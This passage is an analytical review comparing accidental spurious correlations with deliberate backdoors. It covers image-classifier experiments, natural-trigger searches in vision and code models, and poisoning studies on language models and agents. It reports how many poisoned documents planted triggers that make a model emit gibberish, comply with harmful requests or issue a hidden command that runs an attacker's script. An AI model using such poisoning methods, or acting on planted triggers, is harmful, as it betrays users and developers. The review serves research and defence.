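Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, measured how few examples teach a network a false link. They used three sets of small images. MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothes) have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to a random selection of its training images. They left the labels alone, so a marked zero was still labelled "zero". They altered from 0 to 5,000 images on MNIST and Fashion and from 0 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10. For each setting they trained five networks from different random starting points, and they repeated everything with another target class.

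The researchers used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength, and three were random noise spread over the whole image, from faint to strong. They generated each noise pattern once and reused it unchanged. They added the last pattern, which imitated the digit one, to pictures of zeros to test whether a network would link one class with a feature of another.

To measure the link, they defined a *spurious score*. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the network gives to the target class for a test image *x*, and let *x*′ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

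*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) > ε

with ε set to one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 here. Suppose a network gives a picture of a seven a 2% chance of being a zero, and a 15% chance once the pattern is on it. The rise is 13 percentage points, so this picture counts towards the score, even though the network may still answer "seven". The score therefore picks up links that are too weak to change an answer, which an attack success rate would miss.

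With the strongest noise pattern, the score was significantly higher with three altered images than with none in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases a single altered image among 60,000 was enough. The networks also learned the imitation of the digit one, and they learned patterns on CIFAR-10 even though the training procedure kept shifting the images. However, each network went through its training data 70 times, so it saw even a single altered image 70 times.

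A few examples are enough mainly when the pattern is strong. Yang and colleagues measured how far each pattern moves an image from its original pixel values. This distance correlated strongly with the average spurious score, at 0.91 on MNIST, 0.84 on Fashion and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the strongest noise moves an image about 28 times as far as the faintest small mark. The type of network also mattered. Simple fully connected networks learned the strongest small mark from fewer than 100 images, while the deeper networks used on CIFAR-10 hardly learned it at all. The researchers suggest that networks which react strongly to a few pixels learn small marks more easily. Their own test is evidence against this, because the fully connected networks were the least affected when the researchers blanked out random pixels.

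### From a shifted probability to a wrong answer

Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. Across all the networks behind the main results, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, between 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion, and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. A developer who checked only this accuracy would not have noticed the false link, as with the poisoned street-sign classifier.

Yang and colleagues then added the pattern to every test image outside the target class and measured accuracy again. The strongest noise reduced accuracy even in networks that had never seen it in training, because noise makes any picture harder to read, so only an additional fall is evidence of a learned link. That additional fall began at around 10 to 100 altered training images, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. (The paper gives 0.001% to 0.01%, which doesn't match the sizes of its datasets.)

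Controlling the answer reliably takes many more examples. Khaddaj and colleagues' unperturbed clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, which has almost the same design, succeeded only 26% of the time with 2,500 altered images. A few correctly labelled examples can therefore make a class more likely without creating a reliable trigger.

A slight shift can still matter for privacy. Yang and colleagues describe a case from a 2020 paper by Leino and Fredrikson, in which a training set for face recognition contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave the label "Tony Blair" a higher likelihood for any picture with a pink background. Someone could submit pictures of other people against pink and infer that the training set contained such a photograph of Blair. Nobody had planted the pink background, so this is a better example of an accidental rare cue than any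 of the digit experiments. Yang and colleagues found a related effect in their own networks. When only a few training images had the pattern, an attacker could identify them as training images more easily than images in general.

### Autumn, grass and dim light

The digit experiments use artificial patterns, so Yang and colleagues also tested natural ones in NICO++, a collection of photographs. Each photograph has one label for its object and another for its context (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock or water). The collection has sixty object classes and, by the paper's count, 55,838 training images.

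In each trial, the researchers removed every training picture with a chosen context, such as autumn, then put back a small number that all showed the same object, such as an airplane. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for twenty more passes over this set. Then they counted how many test pictures of other objects in autumn the network classified as airplanes. They ran each trial five times and compared the counts with those from networks trained without any autumn pictures.

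Ten pictures, less than 0.02% of the training data, produced a statistically significant increase in wrong answers in five of the nine trials. In dim light, ten were enough for two of the three objects, while bicycles on grass took twenty. A hundred were enough in every trial with dim light or grass. A statistically significant increase can still be a small number of wrong answers.

The design also makes the link easier to learn. The researchers removed all the other autumn pictures, so autumn occurred with only one label, just as a planted trigger does. An ordinary collection with ten autumn airplanes would normally contain some autumn bears as well, and each of those would be evidence against the link. The experiment shows that a natural feature can have the same effect as a planted mark at the same low prevalence, provided that it has no counterexamples.

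### Why the effect starts so steeply

Yang and colleagues explain the steep start with a toy model that has two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Each input has a genuine part, which reveals the class but is noisy, and a separate part that normally contains only noise. In a share γ of the +1 examples, the separate part also contains the pattern. The learner fits a linear model by least squares, with a penalty λ on large weights.

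Let *G* be the squared strength of the genuine feature and *v* its noise variance, and let *S* and *u* be the same quantities for the pattern. When γ is small, the paper's equations imply that adding the pattern raises the model's output by about

(γ/2) × *S*/(*u* + λ) × (*v* + λ)/(*v* + λ + *G*)

(The paper prints *S* instead of *G* in the last denominator, but solving its equations gives *G*.) The middle factor is large when the pattern stands out from the noise around it, so a strong pattern can make up for a small γ. The last factor is the part of the label that the genuine feature doesn't explain.

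The effect then levels off quickly. In an invented case with *G* = 1, *v* = 0.5, no penalty and a pattern 500 times as strong as its noise, the full equations give a rise in score of 0.07 if 0.1% of the +1 examples have the pattern, 0.24 if 1% do and 0.35 if 10% do, so the first 1% adds more than the next 9%. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at γ = 0, though strictly it is a very steep slope, not a jump. An average −1 example scores about −0.67 in this case, so a rise of 0.35 takes it only about halfway to zero, where the answer changes.

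The last factor helps explain why clean-label poisoning is inefficient. If the genuine feature already predicts the label well, a model gains little by also using the mark. The same factor would explain why perturbing the images first helps an attacker. If the altered examples are mislabelled, the genuine feature conflicts with their labels, so a model can fit them only by using the mark or memorising each one. The toy model covers only linear regression, and the researchers don't claim it carries over to neural networks.

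It did suggest two remedies. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages a model from relying on features that few examples contain. Adding random noise to the inputs makes the pattern stand out less. In the experiments, both lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on patterned images with little loss of ordinary accuracy, when the researchers chose the strength well. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, didn't help without also lowering accuracy. None of the methods removed the link completely.

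Deleting the altered images after training didn't work either. The researchers continued training for another 70 passes without them, and separately used a mathematical method to approximate a model that had never seen them. The spurious scores stayed about the same in both cases. A developer who finds the altered images late may therefore have to retrain from scratch, as Khaddaj and colleagues did after removing suspicious examples.

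### Between a shortcut and a clean-label backdoor

A set of marked zeros with correct labels has exactly the form of an unperturbed clean-label attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure resembles poisoning but see three differences: their patterns are simple and not adversarial, they measure probabilities while backdoor research measures changed answers, and they vary the number of altered examples, which that research usually keeps fixed. All three differences concern what the researchers wanted to know, and none would help someone who had only the dataset decide whether an attacker or a dirty scanner had marked twenty zeros.

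The lack of an attacker's goal still affects the results. An attacker would choose the strongest pattern that escapes notice, perturb the images and keep adding examples until the answer changed reliably. Yang and colleagues did none of this, and none of it happens when a shortcut arises by accident. Their patterns also differ from the water backgrounds in Waterbirds, which are common and occur with both labels. The experiments therefore test the case where backdoors and shortcuts are most similar, in which a rare feature appears with only one label and that label is correct.

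In that region, models learn backdoors and accidental shortcuts in the same way almost by construction, since identical training data give identical results whoever prepared them. The experiments add evidence about how many examples are needed. A rare accident can have a measurable effect, so shortcuts need not involve a quarter of the data. The experiments don't show that common shortcuts and backdoors behave alike.

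### Number or share

The image experiments kept the size of each dataset fixed, so they can't separate the effect of the number of altered examples from the effect of their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently during *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, from a very large collection of documents. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

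The experiments used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The largest model therefore received more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The two smaller sizes were also trained at half and double that ratio. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random places, and each combination was repeated three times, for 72 models in all.

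Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the *perplexity* of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training it had increased perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model at the standard ratio and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller. With 500 documents, models of every size also learned the backdoor at a similar point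 in training.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

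The number wasn't entirely constant, because the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many into the same training step. They suspect that the backdoor's success depends on how many separate steps include poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

### When 250 documents are not enough

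The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviours may need more data, and that they didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

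*SilentCall* (2026), a later experiment, supports the caution about complexity. It tested backdoors that make an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, an instruction to another piece of software. Its 161 fine-tuning runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when there were so few clean examples that 750 poisoned ones would make up 49% of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, but more were needed. The outcome depended on the random seed near the threshold.

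At the other end of the range, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with only 90 poisoned samples. Its trigger is the length of the input, which is closer to an accidental cue than a nonsense phrase is, because every text has a length and no reader would recognise it as a mark. The model's accuracy on other inputs fell by less than one percentage point.

| Experiment | Trained effect | Too few | Enough |
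|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, small images | a class becomes more likely | not stated | 1 to 3, with the strongest noise |
| Yang and colleagues, photographs | more wrong answers of one class | 10 in four of nine trials | 10 in five of nine trials |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | hidden tool call | fewer than 750 | about 1,000 in many runs |
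| *MetaBackdoor*, fine-tuning | attacker's chosen output | not stated | 90 for 91% average success |

The rows use different measures of success, so ranking the tasks by difficulty would be unreliable. Raising a probability is much easier than producing a tool call that works nine times out of ten.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts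 on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

These runs used the same amount of data for every model size, so they isolate the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues' flat result is compatible with these results because they increased model size and clean data together. Larger models could have learned more from each example while the extra text diluted the examples somewhat. Yang and colleagues found no such advantage for size among image networks. A network with 134 million parameters was slightly less affected than one with 270,000, although the networks also differed in design. The attack still had some success against Hu and colleagues' largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%,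 or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

### The missing comparison with accidental cues

A direct comparison would keep the number of accidental examples fixed while the rest of the dataset grows. Yang and colleagues used natural cues but datasets of fixed size, while Souly and colleagues varied the size but planted the triggers, so neither made this comparison. The NICO++ design could be adapted for it fairly easily, with ten autumn airplanes among 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 other photographs.

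Even if ten examples were enough each time, the result would apply only to some accidental cues. A planted nonsense phrase doesn't occur in the clean text, so adding clean text adds no counterexamples. However, a developer who collects ten times as many photographs will usually get about ten times as many autumn pictures, including autumn bears. The accidental cues that stay tied to one label as the data grow probably come from a single narrow source, like a photographer's signature. For these, the language-model results suggest that collecting more data from elsewhere won't weaken the link much.

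### What happens inside a poisoned model

Similar numbers of examples could still produce different mechanisms inside a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a difference in GAPERON, a family of French and English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. GAPERON's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

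The study compares the *attention heads* (components that pass information between positions in a text) that matter for a trigger with those that matter for ordinary French. To find the heads that matter for a trigger, the researchers ran a model on English text followed by a fake trigger made of other Latin words. They then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the first token of a French continuation became. A large increase means that the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that matter for ordinary French, they ran the model on English text without a trigger and replaced a head's output with its average output on French text, also without a trigger.

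For each comparison, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects and calculated the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Across the models and the two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two sets of ten chosen at random would have an index below 0.01 on average. The head with the greatest overlap tended to produce similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language.

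This is evidence that the planted triggers partly use components the model already uses to choose its output language. A defence that looks for a separate, abnormal circuit could therefore miss them. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, because the important heads in both comparisons lay mostly in the later layers, which makes some overlap more likely whatever the heads do. A stronger test would compare the trigger heads with the heads for an unrelated behaviour that also depends on later layers.

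Removing the shared heads made German text considerably harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to process French. The index also doesn't measure the size of each head's effect, and between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads.

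The comparison is between a backdoor and a legitimate skill, with no shortcut included, so it can't show that backdoors and shortcuts use the same mechanism. Since the planted behaviour is writing French or German, it would be surprising if the heads that help a model write those languages weren't involved.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, present evidence that could distinguish backdoors from natural links. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many signals, few of them active at once. For each of three backdoors, they identified the ten signals that changed most, and five signals appeared in at least two of these groups. Suppressing one of the five cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of a harmful-advice backdoor by 79%, though they had used neither backdoor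 to choose the signals. For a sentiment backdoor written directly into the model's parameters, the reduction was only 42%.

If such signals occurred only in backdoored models, they would be evidence against the view that backdoors and shortcuts are the same inside a model. But the researchers chose the signals by comparing a base model with its backdoored version, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the link to the trigger. Measuring the same signals in a model with a known natural shortcut would show whether they are specific to planted backdoors.

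### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In an *inductive backdoor*, a model infers the trigger by generalising, so the trigger need not appear in any training example. This complicates the claim that backdoors and shortcuts are one data phenomenon, because Steinmann and colleagues' definition relies on correlations within the dataset, which can't be measured for a feature that no example contains.

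The file paths that Hu and colleagues used are a partial case. The backdoor worked on test prompts whose paths were all absent from the poisoned documents, but every path contained the word "anthropic", so the essential part of the trigger was in the data. The model had to infer how to act on it. In their more effective design, the poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, which stated that such a path calls for the command but never showed an agent running it in a conversation.

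Souly and colleagues describe an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without including that prompt in the training data. The attackers compute the training texts using the model's gradients, which indicate how each change to a text would affect training. Neither searching the dataset for the prompt nor counting how often each phrase occurs with each response would find anything.

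Accidental links could also arise by generalisation. A model that has learned to associate grass with cows may answer "cow" when a picture contains a green carpet, even if no training picture contained one. The link still comes from the data, through the pictures of cows on grass. Inductive backdoors can therefore fit a broader version of the claim, in which both problems come from what a model learns from the data about related features. That version is harder to test, because a low count for a feature no longer means that the model has learned nothing about it.

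## Searches for natural triggers in ordinary datasets and clean models

In the experiments with marked digits and autumn airplanes, researchers created the false links deliberately. If accidents produce the same kind of link, ordinary models trained on data that nobody tampered with should already respond to natural triggers. Researchers can search a clean model for a change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. They can also search a dataset for features that appear with a label suspiciously often, then test whether models react to them. Searches of models have found far more triggers, but searches of datasets give better evidence of where a trigger came from.

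### Known attacks as templates

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched clean models for triggers of the same form as 20 known types of backdoor attack, from small patches to photo filters. They downloaded 40 image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10, and 14 text classifiers. They found 315 triggers, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners designed to find planted triggers found only 24, 53 and 65 in the same models, all of them patches. An earlier version of the paper, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), gives the same number of triggers but counts 56 models.

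Like Manoj and Blum, Tao and colleagues require that a trigger leave the correct label unchanged, which for them means that a person would still give the altered input its original label. People could not check every candidate, so in practice Tao and colleagues used a size limit instead, counting a natural trigger if it changed the input no more than the planted trigger it was modelled on.

For a patch, the altered image is

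*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × δ

calculated pixel by pixel. The mask *m* is 1 where the patch fully covers the image and 0 where the image stays as it was, and δ contains the patch's colours. An optimisation program adjusts *m* and δ to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over a sample of images:

*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*ₜ) + λ*R*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *f* is the model and *L* is its loss when the target class *y*ₜ is treated as the correct label, so *L* falls as the model becomes more confident in *y*ₜ, the wrong answer. *R* is a penalty that rises steeply as the change approaches the size limit, and λ sets its weight. For triggers that resemble photo filters, the program instead adjusts a second network that encodes the image and redraws it in a slightly different style.

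Most of the searches used only 100 images for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model. The researchers then measured the attack success rate on the full test set. On one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, changed the prediction to the target class on 94% of 50,000 images. The planted patch they compare it with covers 4.6% of the picture.

The table gives their results on the 20 CIFAR-10 models for triggers meant to work on images of any class. The researchers tried five or six target classes and report the highest success rate for each model. A random guess would pick the target class 10% of the time.

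| Template | Change to the image | Average success (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | a small block of pixels | 88 | 76–96 |
| Dynamic | a block whose pattern and place depend on the image | 84 | 59–98 |
| Input-aware | a mark whose shape and place depend on the image | 58 | 37–82 |
| Composite | half of another image | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | slight warping that bends lines | 32 | 19–46 |
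| Invisible | faint noise over the whole image | 96 | 73–100 |
| Blend | a semi-transparent pattern | 86 | 61–100 |
| Reflection | an imitation of a reflection in glass | 80 | 60–92 |
| SIG | stripes | 69 | 39–86 |
| Filter | a photo filter | 68 | 30–94 |
| DFST | sunrise lighting | 90 | 74–98 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models have no natural triggers of the WaNet type, and say this is because such twisted lines don't occur in the real world. This is weak as a general explanation, because many of the patches that worked as triggers don't occur in the real world either.

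For the text classifiers, the program searched for words to add. It found triggers of at most ten words in all 14 models, generally with success rates above 80%. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made one model misclassify 90% of film reviews.

### Triggers that change the right answer

Some of these triggers fail the condition that a person would still give the image its original label. The composite trigger replaces half of a picture with part of a picture from another class. Tao and colleagues say its near-perfect success is unsurprising. If half of a picture of a cat shows an airplane, "airplane" is a reasonable answer. The size limit allows this trigger because the planted composite trigger also covers half of the image.

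One of the film review examples has the same problem. To make a negative review look positive, the program put "compelling refreshing refreshing" in front of it. These are words of praise, so a sentiment classifier should take them into account, even if it gives them too much weight here. The same objection applies to Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball. "Tomatoes" is a better example because it expresses no opinion. The model may have learned to associate the word with one sentiment from reviews that mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, but Tao and colleagues didn't count how often it appears in positive and negative reviews.

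### From finding a trigger to blaming the data

An optimised patch can work even if no training picture contained anything like it. A patch of 22 by 22 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 1,452 numbers that the program can adjust, and the program needs to find only one combination that the model handles badly. Such a patch might be an ordinary adversarial example. Researchers already knew that a single faint pattern, called a *universal adversarial perturbation*, can fool a model on most images.

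Tao and colleagues reply that these perturbations are a narrower category, because they change each pixel only slightly and aren't designed to produce a particular wrong answer. Their definition also covers patches, filters and other large changes with a chosen target. The categories differ in the form of the change and the attacker's goal, so the distinction is irrelevant to what caused the weakness.

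They also tested five ImageNet networks whose developers had trained them to resist adversarial examples. Patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of them. On the fifth, which had the strongest protection, no patch within the size limit worked, but that network classified only 56% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 76% for a normally trained one. The patches' success on the other four doesn't show that they have a different cause either, because the protective training limited the total change to an image, and a bright patch can exceed that limit while covering few pixels.

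Another of their results makes the adversarial explanation more plausible. They invented a type of trigger that changes the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains. None of the 20 attacks used this type of trigger. The program found one for the CIFAR-10 models as well, with an average success rate of 89%. The pattern looks like raindrops or ripples. Since the search succeeded even with a newly invented type of trigger, the models probably have many kinds of weaknesses, and it would be surprising if each one came from its own misleading cue in the data.

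Tao and colleagues have some evidence that natural triggers depend on the training data. They optimised triggers on three CIFAR-10 models at once and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, though one type worked on only about half of the test images in some models. They also trained three models, each on a different random 80% of the training images. Triggers found in one model succeeded 81% to 96% of the time in the others, and all the triggers were mostly blue pixels.

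These results show that the triggers don't depend on the quirks of a single model. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a contrasting result for image encoders, networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar pictures. The researchers optimised almost empty images to match chosen targets. Images made for one encoder, CLIP, succeeded 93.9% of the time on CLIP but 0.6% of the time on another encoder, DINOv3. Images made for DINOv3 succeeded 85.5% of the time on DINOv3 but 0.2% of the time on CLIP. These are complete images, not marks added to a photograph, but they show that an optimised input can be very specific to one model.

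Transfer between models is still weak evidence about the dataset. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatyński, 2026) points out that earlier research had found that universal adversarial perturbations transfer between architectures. The three models in the test with random selections also had mostly the same training data, because any two selections share about 80% of their images. Tao and colleagues didn't include a model trained on different photographs of the same ten classes. If the blue patches had also worked on such a model, the particular CIFAR-10 images would have been a poor explanation.

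Their most informative result comes from comparing a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and learns how they relate. Triggers found in the ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer. One trigger found in the transformer contained recognisable features of the target class, and it succeeded 80% of the time there and 72% of the time on the ResNet-50. The same search can therefore produce patterns that mainly exploit one kind of network and patterns that reflect something in the pictures, and the total of 315 doesn't distinguish between them. A trigger that shows parts of the target class might also just be adding a little of the real object, as the composite trigger does.

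Training with a smaller batch size, meaning fewer images in each step, lowered the success of existing triggers by about 20 percentage points. Most other changes to training had less effect, and the triggers still worked about half the time or better. Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause, but their experiments support a more modest claim, that similar data and similar architectures tend to produce models with similar weaknesses.

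Mandal and colleagues cite an argument by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples are themselves features that models learned from misleading patterns in the data. If so, even a patch that looks random could be both an adversarial example and a product of the training pictures. But an auditor couldn't search the dataset for that patch and count the labels of the pictures containing it, as one can with hats or water backgrounds. For an audit, the patch would be more like the triggers of inductive backdoors, which never appear in the training data.

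### Variable names that mislead code models

Chen and colleagues searched for natural triggers in models of computer code, considering only new names for variables and functions. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, so it doesn't change whether the code has a security flaw. This avoids the problem with composite images, at least when the task is to detect security flaws. They also searched in three other tasks: ranking pieces of code for a search query, summarising code in a sentence, and repairing faulty code.

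Their 44 test cases combined five models with various tasks and targets. In summarisation, for example, the aim was to make a model write "close" instead of "open". In repair, the aim was to make it replace a symbol with its opposite, such as "equal" with "not equal". The researchers searched with a tool designed to reconstruct planted triggers. It tries different word fragments in a name and keeps those that move the model closest to the target answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the three models they trained on each task. Each range covers the different targets.

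| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting flaws | 18.1–57.2 | 2.8–9.9 | 62.3–73.8 |
| Summarising code | 1.3–9.9 | 7.1–22.4 | 1.0–5.2 |
| Repairing code | 2.2–9.1 | 1.2–6.0 | 1.2–3.9 |

Chen and colleagues call natural backdoors prevalent based on these figures. That seems too strong for summarisation and repair, where most triggers failed more than 90% of the time. The high rates all come from flaw detection, a task with two possible answers on which the three models were only 60% to 66% accurate. A model that often fails to distinguish flawed code from sound code has little evidence to outweigh a misleading name. By comparison, planted triggers succeeded close to 100% of the time on all three models.

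The other two models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, had about a billion parameters each. In summarisation, success rates ranged from 2.6% to 10.4%. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and searched it for triggers. One trigger, which changes "open" to "close", succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-3.5. Two others worked on the imitation but not on GPT-3.5, and a fourth didn't work even on the imitation.

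The triggers moved code to an average position 24% to 32% of the way down the list of code search results. After the researchers trained the models to ignore the triggers, the average was 47% to 50%. In one example, changing the variable name `path` to `filename` moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second for the query "Read credentials from file". A programmer could easily make that change innocently, since `filename` occurs in 3.7% of the Python examples in the dataset.

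Other triggers are much less natural. For example, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` made CodeBERT overlook a security flaw. Chen and colleagues searched the flaw-detection dataset for the trigger's parts and found "TYPE" in 10% of the examples, "Token" in only two examples, and "Choice" in none. That dataset can't have taught the model a link between "Choice" and sound code. The link might come from the much larger body of code CodeBERT was pretrained on, or it might be an adversarial effect of an unfamiliar name.

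### Testing whether biased words cause the effect

Chen and colleagues did more than Tao and colleagues to connect triggers with the data. For each word fragment *t* in the training code, they calculated *x*ₜ, the share of its occurrences that come with the target word. They then compared this share with the shares for all the other fragments:

*z* = (*x*ₜ − μ)/σ

where μ is the average share and σ is the standard deviation. They called a fragment biased if *z* was above 3. All six of the CodeBERT triggers that they checked, two for code search and four for summarisation, contained at least one biased fragment.

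They then removed one fragment at a time. Removing an unbiased fragment usually made little difference, but removing the biased one weakened the trigger considerably. For example, a trigger for the query word "file" moved code to 31% of the way down the list, but only to 41% without `filename`. This is good evidence that the trigger depends on a word linked with the target in the data, and it fits less well with the idea that any odd string of characters would work.

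The link may not be spurious. The biased fragments in the summarisation triggers were "close", "open", "read" and "write", the same words that the attack was meant to produce. In code search they were "filename", for the query word "file", and "data", for the query word "data". A variable called `filename` is a fair sign that a piece of code deals with files, although the models give such names too much weight when the rest of the code contradicts them. A training method that removed the names' influence entirely would probably make code search worse.

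Chen and colleagues also tested the five most biased fragments for each task, those with the highest *z*, as triggers. These were far less effective than the optimised names and only slightly better than random fragments. Chen and colleagues infer that biased words need to appear in particular combinations. The weak results may also be partly due to the measure. A fragment that occurs only once has a share of either 0% or 100%, so its *z* can be very high by chance, and a model would be unlikely to learn much from a single example.

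The transfer tests are similarly mixed. Triggers usually became weaker when moved to another model, but they kept more of their effect between models trained on the same dataset than between two copies of one model, one trained on Python and the other on Java. That supports the data explanation. However, the two copies had the same pretraining, so even the triggers that still worked after being moved between them could come from shared data. Changing seven training settings one at a time had little effect on the flaw-detection trigger, which still succeeded about 40% of the time.

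In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved the model's internal representation of the code by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for a natural trigger. Only code with the planted trigger formed a cluster separate from ordinary code. This counts against the claim that models learn both kinds of trigger in the same way. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the planted triggers nearly always worked and the natural ones often failed. A planted trigger weakened to the natural triggers' success rate might also cause a smaller shift.

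### Starting from the dataset

A search that begins with the data can avoid the main weakness of optimised triggers. Mandal and colleagues searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, without optimising them against any model. They chose each pattern before testing a model's response to it, so they couldn't tailor it to a weakness unrelated to the training data.

Such a search must account for chance correlations. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so testing 1,000 candidate patterns against each class would take a million tests. Even if no pattern were truly linked to any class, about 10,000 tests would come out positive at a 1% false positive rate. Mandal and colleagues used statistical controls to remove random correlations, then added the remaining patterns to images.

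The patterns changed the models' predictions in the expected direction across different architectures. They were also more targeted than generic corruptions such as noise or blur. This comparison is important because almost any damage to an image can cause errors. If a pattern raises the score of the class it accompanies in ImageNet more than equally visible noise does, damage alone can't explain the result.

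This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary image dataset contains natural triggers, but it doesn't show how harmful they are. A pattern can change predictions reliably without changing the final answer, as in the experiments with a few marked digits. A pattern linked to a class may also be part of what that class looks like. For example, black and white stripes are strongly linked to "zebra", and a model that ignored them would be worse at recognising zebras. Mandal and colleagues recommend that people who audit datasets treat spurious patterns as possible openings for an attack, as well as a source of bias. Auditors would first have to separate the spurious patterns from the useful ones.

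Research on physical triggers, such as a pair of glasses or a sticker, requires many photographs in which the trigger really appears, and taking them is slow. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues (2022) instead searched two large collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that already appear alongside the main subjects. Their candidate triggers included jeans, T-shirts and plastic bags in ImageNet, and glasses, chairs and wheels in Open Images.

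The researchers call the results "natural backdoor datasets", but these objects aren't yet natural triggers. Training produced a backdoor only after the researchers relabeled the photographs that contained the object, for example by giving another class's label to pictures of dogs and bicycles that also showed jeans. In the terms used here, this is dirty-label poisoning with a trigger that was already in the picture.

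The objects that suit this attack are poor candidates for accidental shortcuts. An attacker wants an object, such as jeans, that appears with many classes, so that there are plenty of photographs to relabel. But a model trained on those photographs with correct labels learns that jeans don't indicate any particular class. The study therefore shows that an attacker could poison ordinary datasets by relabeling photographs without editing them, but not that models trained on those datasets already have backdoors.

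### Designs that could rule out an adversarial example

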